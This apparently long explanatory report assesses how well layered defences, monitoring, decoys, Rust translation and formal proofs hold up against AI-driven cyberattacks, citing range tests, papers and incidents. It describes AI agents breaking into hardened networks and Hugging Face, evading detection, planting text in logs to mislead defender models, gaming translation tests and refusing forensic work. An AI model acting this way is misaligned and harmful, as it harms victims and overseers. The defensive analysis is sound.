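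Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that an attacker who fails at the second layer has to start again from outside. An undetected intruder keeps his foothold and tries the second layer again. He then needs an average of five tries per layer, or 15 for all three layers, whereas starting over after each failure would take an average of 125 attempts. Layers protect much better if defenders detect the intruder and remove him between tries.

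If a layer only adds to the attacker's work, the 20% is the chance that each attempt gets through. For a barrier, it may instead be the chance that the barrier has a hole at all. If there is no hole, every attempt fails, however many the attacker makes. The table compares the two cases, assuming that attackers find any hole that exists.

| Three layers at one company | One attempt | 500 attempts |
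|---|---|---|
| All three only cost effort | 0.8% | 98% |
| Two cost effort, one is a barrier | 0.8% | 20% |
| All three are barriers | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| All three are barriers, but one identity system controls them | 5.8% | 5.8% |

A single real barrier therefore protects better against repeated attempts than another layer that only adds effort for the attacker. But even three barriers of this quality don't protect every company. An attacker who tries 500 companies with such defences can expect to find about four with a hole in all three barriers.

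The last row covers a shared weakness. Companies often use one identity system to decide who may log in, who may change the firewall and who may delete backups. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker can take over an administrator's account in that system. The account opens all three layers at once, so the total risk is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.058, or 5.8%

That is seven times the risk without the shared system. Adding a fourth layer under the same administrators would lower the company's risk only to about 5.2%. The company would gain more by putting its backups under separate accounts. CISA's red team benefited from this kind of weakness, because one set of administrator credentials gave it access to the whole Windows network.

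### The AI Security Institute's ranges

These calculations use invented probabilities. The best measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI previously relied on separate hacking puzzles. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

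| Range | Network | Steps | First completed by | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | 32 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with a newer version |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | 7 | The newer Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company, no planted route | No fixed number | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reported December 2026 | 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 completed runs |

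In The Last Ones, the model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials and move between machines to steal data from a protected internal database. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that this would take a human expert about twenty hours. The success rates for the first two ranges come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs on The Last Ones that used up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that companies charge for when people use their models. A run of 100 million tokens would cost about $230 at the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy, though prices differ between models.

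In the spring, these results were still partly reassuring. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported in April that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on a different set of ranges and found that they were far from reliable at carrying out attacks from start to finish. Their results varied widely between runs, and they struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in.

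Meanwhile, access to these abilities was spreading. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes from a joint British and American assessment in July that a full attack on a weakly defended company network no longer requires one of a few closed models.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it contains no deliberate weak route for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a route that nobody planted.

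The range had several of the layers described above. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists separate account directories for the corporate, management and research networks, rather than one for everything. Administrators used a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and security software ran on the machines. Each model started on a computer with network access but no login for the company's systems, and had to take control of the research network's Windows systems by recovering a stored form of the main administrator's password.

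| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Given only the goal, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

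Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into this network reliably. If its true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of twelve straight successes would be less than 5%. But all the runs attacked the same network. AISI showed that Zero Energy's barriers had holes that the models could find every time, but did not measure how many other well-defended networks have such holes.

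The conditions also favoured the attacker in several ways:

- **Safeguards.** AISI switched off the protections that normally make the models refuse such work. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around these safeguards, so some attempts would still succeed.
- **Active defenders.** The security software worked automatically, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. At a real company, an attack lasting 15 hours gives defenders some chance to interrupt it.
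- **Starting access.** An error in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly. They should have had to break into the outer systems first. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers this equivalent to starting with a foothold.
- **Missing protections.** Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine, was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The patches dated from before September 2026.

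The models' starting access matters most here because it let them bypass the outermost layer, so the test gives little information about that layer. The next version of the range will test separately how well models break in from outside and how well they move around once inside.

The models had no internet access, which made the task harder. The effect of the network's design is difficult to judge. It was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, so it offered fewer ways in than most companies' networks do, but also less to search. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a human guiding the model might improve it.

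A well-designed internal network that nobody is monitoring no longer seems to stop the best models once they have a foothold. At $168 per success, the cost is little deterrent.

Most attackers don't yet need this much skill. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited new weaknesses. Ordinary layered defences would still block many of the attacks that an organisation with exposed services and reused passwords is likely to face.

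### Irregular's hardened targets

In September 2026, Irregular, the firm that had run Google's hacking test, seemed to find the opposite. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra was one of the two models that broke into Zero Energy in every completed run.

Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

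| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days along the way. One was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and let the model run its own code in the affected process, though Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. Another was in a widely used database system and would let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it. A company with a segmented network would keep most intruders from reaching that server.

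The two results don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of target. FrontierCyber sets objectives on particular products, and the makers of the best-defended ones have spent years fixing weaknesses. Zero Energy is a whole network, so an attacker can avoid a well-defended product and use any combination of other products, settings and accounts that leads to the goal. It also lacked some protections and recent patches, and its outer layer had failed.

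OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber risk separates the two abilities. A model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Irregular's result mainly concerns the first ability and Zero Energy the second, so a model could have the second without the first.

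Irregular's finding offers only limited reassurance. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", and its difficulty levels are rough predictions, since GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Astra also scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the hard challenges. Defenders can reasonably conclude that strongly hardened products resisted this model in September, but not that they will resist its successors.

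### Using AI to check the layers

Experts built and reviewed Zero Energy, but it still had a router error, and most companies have less help. Patches won't correct a company's own mistakes in its settings, so the company has to find them itself. AI agents can search for these mistakes the way an attacker would.

AISI tried this on its own cloud systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a test copy of its research platform, which contained no real data. The staff assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and asked whether he could gain more rights, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. They used three methods:

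1. A coding agent read the platform's source code and listed possible problems.
2. An agent working alone in the test copy tried to reach information that a researcher should not see.
3. A security specialist directed a model, approved each action before it ran, and followed up the most promising leads by hand.

The second and third methods both found a serious flaw in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other users' work and data, without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the steps once they saw them, but thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw. One model found it using less than £150 worth of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth.

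Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious problems, but also the most noise. Many of the problems were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate choices, and AISI had already dealt with others elsewhere in the code. Only its most experienced engineers could sort through the reports, so this method took the most staff time, even though it was the easiest to start. The £1,000 figure doesn't include that work.

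The agents in the test copy could check their own guesses, as Mozilla's could. A company that adopts the idea should also use a test environment, where a mistaken command can't stop the business. It may not need the most advanced model, since every model AISI used found something worth fixing.

This is a single case in which security specialists examined a system they knew well, and AISI doesn't say how many problems its models missed. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published a similar case study, which it carried out with AISI. Neither exercise can show that a network will stay safe for long, because any later change to the settings can open a new route for attackers. AISI plans to repeat its search as models improve.

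## Can defenders detect and respond fast enough?

The freight company had 26 days to notice its intruder. An AI agent may need less than a day to complete an attack, as the tests on Zero Energy showed. Monitoring helps only if defenders notice an intruder before it reaches its goal and can then keep it out.

### From a log entry to a response

To detect an intruder, defenders first need records of what happens on their systems. Servers log who connects and when. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) sensors on laptops and servers record which programs start and what they do. Each record should go straight to a separate system, because intruders delete logs, as the one in the Ivanti case did.

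Software then searches the records for signs of an attack. A rule describes activity known to be suspicious, such as 50 failed logins in a minute. An anomaly model learns what is normal and flags departures from it. The failed-login rule would have missed the freight company's intruder, who had a working administrator's password, but an anomaly model might have flagged his unusual connection to the backup server.

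An analyst decides whether the alarm is real. If it is, the team isolates the machine from the network or revokes the login the intruder is using. The team also has to find out how the intruder got in and close that route to prevent a return.

Analysts often slow the response because most of the alarms they have to check are false. Suppose a company has 20,000 logins a day, two of them by an intruder, and its software flags both of those and 0.5% of the rest. An analyst gets 102 alarms, 100 of them false, and needs 17 hours to check them at ten minutes each. If the company acts only when a second, independent signal with the same error rate also flags the login, it can expect one false alarm every two days.

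### How fast do intruders move?

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine they access to another. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that financially motivated criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025, a 65% increase in speed that implies an average of about 48 minutes the year before. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. The figures come from attacks that CrowdStrike observed, and the firm sells products that promise a faster response.

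Victims usually take far longer to notice. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days between break-in and discovery, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who use their jobs to gain access. These figures cover attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, so they leave out undiscovered intrusions. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the cases, outsiders reported it in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%, usually to demand money.

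Long intrusions also outlast the logs needed to investigate them. Mandiant found that attackers using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, stayed in victims' systems for an average of 393 days, while companies typically keep logs for 90 days.

Mandiant also measured how quickly criminals who break into a system pass the access to a second group. The median time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The groups now cooperate directly, and the first often installs the second's tools during the break-in, which could explain the drop without AI. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, so most of these speeds probably describe people using ordinary scripts.

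More recent figures are patchy. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that alarms set off by AI agents were increasing 2.5 times as fast as those set off by people. It didn't separate attackers' agents from companies' own, which can also look suspicious.

### Expelling an attacker who can keep trying

The previous section's attacker had a 0.8% chance of getting past three layers on each attempt, and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. Now suppose that each attempt also has a 5% chance of getting him expelled for good. In the other 94.2% of cases nothing happens and he tries again. His chance of eventually winning, *P*, is then

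*P* = 0.008 + 0.942 × *P*

which gives

*P* = 0.008 / 0.058 ≈ 14%

This limit applies however many attempts the attacker plans. The average campaign ends after about 17, so having the resources for 500 helps him little.

| Chance of expulsion per attempt | Attacker's chance of winning within 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 4% |

A defender who detects only 1 in 100 attempts still cuts the attacker's chance of success by more than half.

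The calculation depends on the questionable assumption that defenders shut the attacker out for good. If he can get back in four times, for five campaigns in all, his chance of winning rises to 52%. The calculation also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to be detected, but a careful attacker may learn what sets off the alarms.

Defenders can make an intruder less likely to succeed by responding faster. Suppose an intruder needs 15 hours on average to reach the backups, and the defenders need 60 hours on average to notice and remove him. If the two times are independent and follow exponential distributions, the intruder gets there first with a probability of 60 / (60 + 15), or 80%. Cutting the defenders' average time to three hours reduces this to 17%.

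### AI attackers facing live defences

The UK institute's ranges had no active defenders, so they don't show how well models avoid detection. Irregular runs evasion tests in which a model must complete a task without being caught by endpoint detection and response (EDR) software or other monitoring. It reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of its attempts, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average score on long attack scenarios rose much more, from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also reached 100% on the short tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws.

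This suggests that stealth has improved more slowly than other hacking skills, but the test is small. There are only 22 short tasks across all areas, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. The two it never solved must both be evasion tasks, since it always succeeded in the other areas. A 52% success rate is also enough for an attacker who can try many companies.

**Hugging Face.** During a test in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a technology firm that hosts AI models and datasets. The case shows an AI agent against a real security team. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that it had administrator rights on multiple clusters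 in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face was using a language model to sort its security alarms, and a combination of signals exposed the break-in. But the agent spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to the company's timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the agent's last action to 13 July, after the security team cut its network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that an earlier alarm had not reached anyone promptly.

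The agent used ordinary methods. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules already watch for the kinds of behaviour involved. That is plausible, but matching rules to an attack afterwards is easier than picking out the right alert during a weekend attack.

**AI defenders.** In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders in 20 runs on two simulated networks. One network represented a company with about 20 machines, and the other represented two military-grade organisations with about 15 machines in total. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, told to imitate one of five state-linked hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or the much smaller alias2-mini, and had 30 minutes to prepare. The attacker then had about five and a half hours.

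| Network | Defender | Machines taken per run | Time until the defender noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 2 to 8 | 21 minutes to 2 hours; never in one run |
| Company | alias2-mini | 6 to 12 | 8 minutes to 2 hours; never in two runs |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 10 to 90 minutes |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 in four runs, 2 in one | 16 minutes in one run; never or not recorded in four |

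The defender that noticed its attacker after eight minutes still lost all 12 machines, so early detection didn't decide the result. Changing the preset passwords before the attack helped most. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attacker used preset passwords to take over Velociraptor, a tool that security staff use to inspect and control machines. The attacker's commands then looked like ordinary administration.

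The defenders also did damage. One left a readable password in a script meant to protect the Windows machines, and the attacker found it. Another caused five incidents by making overly aggressive changes, and a third locked itself out while tightening the rules for remote logins.

The attackers won every run on the company network and none on the military one, and Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout alone decided who won. That conclusion is too strong, because they compared only two networks, which also had different passwords. The scoring was also inconsistent. A run in which the attacker took two machines counted as a win on the company network, but another with two counted as a successful defence on the military one because the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended. An AI attacker with no opponent had earlier needed about 48 hours to take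 the whole military network, compared with four for the company's, so five and a half hours might not have been enough even without a defender.

An earlier study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence that the defenders made a difference, because it compared attacks on the same two networks with and without an AI defender. On the military network, the defender cut the number of compromised machines from 16 to none. On the company network, it cut the number by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its speed without a defender. When alias2-mini defended the company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did but still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Most of the researchers in both studies work for Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini and the software that runs the agents.

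### What can run without a person?

If an intruder can spread within half an hour, a team that has to wake an analyst first will often be too late. Software can carry out the technical part of a response almost at once. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) connected a fake login service to a gateway that controls access to data. When an attacker tried the fake service, the gateway refused the attacker's next request for data within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, even though the attacker held a valid key. A legitimate program using the same gateway completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single measurement in a small laboratory.

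The harder problem is deciding which actions are safe to automate when the alarm may be false. For the freight company, a reasonable division might be:

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| End a session and ask for a new login | An employee logs in again | Software |
| Suspend one login for 15 minutes | An employee waits | Software |
| Isolate one laptop | An employee can't work until someone releases it | Software, if two signals agree |
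| Isolate the remote-access server | Nobody can work from home | A person, or software under rules agreed in advance |
| Change every password or rebuild servers | Days of disruption | A person |

The first three actions affect one user and are easy to undo. The rules for the server matter most at night, when the company could accept losing remote access for a few hours but may have nobody awake to decide. The self-inflicted damage in Balassone and colleagues' runs is a good reason not to let AI agents carry out anything in the last row.

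The response should also target something the attacker can't easily replace. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that in the password theft Google described in September, the attacker's agents changed their network addresses without an operator. Blocking one address would have achieved little. Revoking a stolen login is more useful, unless the agent has several others.

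Measured results from real security teams are scarce. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and estimates that this took hours instead of days. The estimate covers the investigation, not the time to the first alarm. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

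AISI was quicker in a similar accident. OpenAI reports that on 28 July, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers by OpenAI models it was testing, and that AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. However, AISI could stop the tests that were running the models, and few victims have that option.

### Decoys for AI agents

A decoy is a fake password, file or machine that has no legitimate use, so anyone who accesses it is probably an intruder. Defenders have used decoys against human attackers for decades. Decoys may have another use against AI agents, which tend to treat what they read as true.

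Ghifiardi tested both ideas on a mock records service with a real weakness, a page that revealed a working key. In the first trial, decoys stood beside the weakness. The AI attacker ignored them, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. The second trial compared three versions of the service over 60 sessions:

| Version | Attacker exported the records | Attacker detected and cut off |
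|---|---|---|
| The page reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page is gone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page reveals a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Only removing the leak prevented attacks, while the fake key helped detect them. In the expulsion formula, fixing the weakness lowers the attacker's chance of success, and placing a decoy on the attacker's path raises the chance of expulsion. The attackers were small models, and in the second trial Ghifiardi told them where to look, so a stronger agent might behave differently.

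Decoys can also prevent break-ins if using one redirects the attacker to a copy of the application. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a model read each web application's source code and plan fake pages and passwords for it. Once a visitor used one of these, or sent an obvious attack to a part of the application that the model had marked as risky, a router sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy, while the flaw in the real application stayed unpatched.

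| Attacker | Applications | Compromised without decoys | Compromised with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used in designing the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. Nine of its 40 runs against the decoys in the middle row were invalid or never started, but none of the recorded runs compromised the real application. Its exploits often worked, but only on the copy. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in under 30 seconds. Planning the decoys cost a little over $2 per application.

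ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks with decoys. In five of those reports, it had correctly identified another item as a decoy. An attacker relying on such reports would waste time on worthless data. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

The study didn't test a router that just blocked the attacker, so it can't show that sending attackers to the copy was better than blocking them. Each attacker also kept one identity, whereas a real one could return from a new address as a new visitor. To check for false alarms, the researchers sent a harmless program to browse the pages, and the router never flagged it as an attacker. But real customers also log in, search and upload files, and the program did none of these. A customer sent to the copy by mistake would have stayed there.

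Attackers will adapt to decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites an experiment with 130 professional human testers. Those who were told that decoys might be present made less progress, even when they couldn't reliably spot them. AI agents may not become hesitant in the same way, and Roh and colleagues point to evidence that suitable instructions can make these agents good at recognising decoys.

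AI has also weakened the assumption that only intruders touch decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent already had the correct key but used a fake one it found instead, and the gateway cut it off. A company whose own agents explore its systems should treat a touched decoy as strong evidence of an intrusion but not proof, and respond first with a brief block, such as Ghifiardi's 15-minute one.

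### Misleading the defender's AI

Attackers can plant text for the defender's AI in the same way. Logs record text that an intruder chooses, such as the username in a failed login or the name of a file. If a language model reads the logs to look for attacks, the intruder controls part of its input. For example, the intruder might enter a "username" that describes the surrounding activity as a routine test.

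*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested attacks on three jobs that security teams give to models: classifying log entries, summarising them and recommending a response. Direct orders to ignore the evidence didn't work. The strongest attack on classification was text that gave the model a different role to play. Summaries were much easier to corrupt than classifications or recommendations, which is a problem because an analyst short of time may read only the summary.

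The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, on 200 log entries per condition, so the results may not hold for current models. But the weakness comes from the setup, because a model can't judge an attack without reading what the attacker wrote. A team can limit the damage by marking outside text as untrusted and, where possible, having the model choose from a fixed list of answers. Ordinary detection rules should run alongside the model, which should be able to add alarms but not silence the ones the rules raise. Analysts should also be able to open the original log entries behind any summary.

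## Can whole classes of flaws be removed?

Finding and fixing flaws one at a time never ends while programmers keep adding new ones. For some kinds of flaw, a software maker can instead choose a programming language that prevents the mistake, or hardware that limits the harm. Memory errors are the biggest target. Wallach (2026) writes in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows involve memory errors in C or C++.

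### Writing past the end of a buffer

Wallach gives the example of a short C program that checks a password. The program reserves eight bytes of memory, called a buffer, for what the user types, and keeps a flag that starts at 0 and becomes 1 if the password is right. It copies the input into the buffer without checking its length. If someone types 12 characters, the last four are written to the memory just after the buffer. If the flag is stored there, it is no longer 0, and the program accepts a user who doesn't know the password. Even the correct password overflows the buffer by one byte, because it has eight characters and C adds a zero byte to mark the end of a text.

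C and C++ allow this because they let programs use raw memory addresses. An address shows where the buffer starts but not where it ends, so the programmer has to keep track of the length. Another common memory error is use after free, in which a program frees a piece of memory but later uses its old address, where something else may now be stored.

Rust stores a buffer's length with the buffer and stops a program that tries to write past the end. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program, also tracks which part of the code owns each piece of memory, and it rejects code that could use memory after it has been released. Java and Python are memory-safe too, but they manage memory while the program runs, which makes them less suitable for the core of an operating system.

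Rust programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware or calling a C library. Reviewers can search for these blocks and concentrate on them, whereas in C any line might contain a memory error. Hurley (2024) cites a report by international agencies that found memory-unsafe code in 52% of 172 critical open-source projects.

### Android's move to Rust

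The best long-term evidence comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Google left most of Android's old code alone and wrote more and more of the new code in Rust. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The drop in the count matters because the share could also fall if other flaws became more common.

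The number of flaws could fall without a rewrite because flaws in unchanged code become rarer over time, as they did in OpenBSD. Google estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. At a constant rate of decline, half of the flaws would disappear every 1.7 to 2.8 years. Suppose a program has 1,000 memory errors with a half-life of two years, all new code is in Rust, and no old code is rewritten. About 500 errors would be left after two years, 250 after four and 125 after six.

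AI weakens this argument for leaving old code alone. Google's estimate covers only flaws that the tools of the time could find, so it omits some that AI has since found, such as the 20-year-old memory error in Firefox.

The comparison between languages is more reliable. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. One case is a tiny sample, but even if Google was lucky and the expected number was five or six, the rate would be about one per million lines. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but that could hardly explain a thousandfold difference.

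The one vulnerability was a buffer overflow in image-reading code written in unsafe Rust. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Google fixed the flaw before any public release. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, would have made the flaw unexploitable anyway, because it surrounds large pieces of memory with regions that programs can't access.

Rust also seems to have made Google's programmers faster. Changes in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than changes in C++, and Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but the teams that chose Rust may still have had easier tasks.

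### Translating old code with AI

Rewriting old code by hand is expensive. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. He manages TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme that DARPA (2024) announced in July 2024 to automate most of this work. Six teams started in June 2025. DARPA wants the translated code to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer's code.

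Others have proposed rewriting code on a similar scale. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a $100 million project to secure 100 million lines of open-source code by 2030. That December the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt announced a goal of eliminating all of the company's C and C++ code by 2030. He later said that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows with AI.

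Older translation tools follow fixed rules and produce Rust that still uses raw addresses inside unsafe blocks, so most of the danger remains. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, from another TRACTOR team, warns that AI alone produces errors and invented code, and proposes combining AI with program analysis that checks each step.

Three projects in 2026 used AI to translate software into Rust. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversion of six interpreters, programs that run code in another language. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's translation of a program based on libgit2, a library for tracking versions of source code. The largest project translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how Sumner moved it from Zig, a newer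 language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer.

| Program | Original code | Cost of the AI | Unsafe code left | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six interpreters | 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C each | $460 to $1,780 each | None | Passed all supplied tests, but only 62% to 92% of unseen ones |
| libgit2 program | 112,000 lines of C | About $2,500 | None | Some commands crashed until a programmer and an AI repaired them |
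| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | About $165,000 | About 4% | Passed all existing tests; 19 known regressions, all since fixed |

To test security, Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into one of the interpreters and translated it. Fourteen disappeared, four turned into less serious failures such as a crash, and two remained, both of which let an attacker crash the program. No memory corruption was left. Five of the six translated interpreters typically took 28% to 51% longer per test. Bun, by contrast, became 2% to 5% faster.

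Bun's translation cost $165,000, or about 31 cents per line of old code, not counting Sumner's own time. Anthropic (2026) estimates that a million-line migration used to cost $3 to $4 million. Bun's Rust version has about a million lines, so by that estimate AI cut the cost about twentyfold. Comparing 31 cents with $1,000 a line would exaggerate the saving. Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model that did the work.

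Showing that the new program behaves like the old one is much harder. Most of Bun's regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. For example, one internal check in the Zig code also added a file to a list. Rust leaves that kind of check out of finished releases, so the file was no longer added and a feature broke, though it still worked in the versions programmers use for testing. Such a bug is a nuisance in a web tool, but a similar one in a login check could let an attacker in.

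The compiler can't catch such mistakes. Intel's translation of the libgit2 program compiled even though some functions were empty placeholders. Repairing the program enough to run its benchmark took eight hours of human work and $6.50 of AI use.

A good set of tests therefore matters more than the translation, and Bun had an unusually good one, with over a million checks written in a third language. The AI must also be prevented from passing the tests without a working translation. When Wang and colleagues tried to translate their largest interpreter all at once, an agent passed tests by running the original C program in the background. In a second attempt, the agent in charge told the checking agents to validate only tests that already passed. Wang and colleagues avoided these problems by translating a minimal version first and then restoring the features one by one.

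Many old programs have poor tests, but AI can help write better ones. Arvinte and Cornelius had Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries. The tests covered a median of 91% of the possible paths at each decision in the code and cost a median of $4.20 per library. They guided translations as well as tests written by experts did, but none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines. The maintainers must also be willing to replace code they know with code they have never read, which is hard for a volunteer team with a backlog.

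### Machine-checked proofs

A test checks a program on one input at a time, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do, for every possible input. For the freight company's login code, the specification might be that no session opens unless a check has succeeded for that user. A program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

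seL4, an operating system core that keeps programs separate from each other, is the best-known verified system in use. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009. It covered about 8,700 lines of C and took around 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, including work on the tools. In a later DARPA trial on an unmanned helicopter, professional hackers started with control of one compartment and could not break out of it.

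AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs take. Its mistakes do less harm here than in translation, because the checker rejects a faulty proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave models thousands of specifications and asked for code and a proof that it met each one. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but on only 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust, and 27% in Lean. The tasks were mostly small, nowhere near the size of a whole operating system, but current models are much better than those of 2025.

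A proof shows only that code meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong or incomplete. For example, if the specification for a sorting function requires only that the result be in order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. If an AI writes both the code and the specification, a person should at least read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the code.

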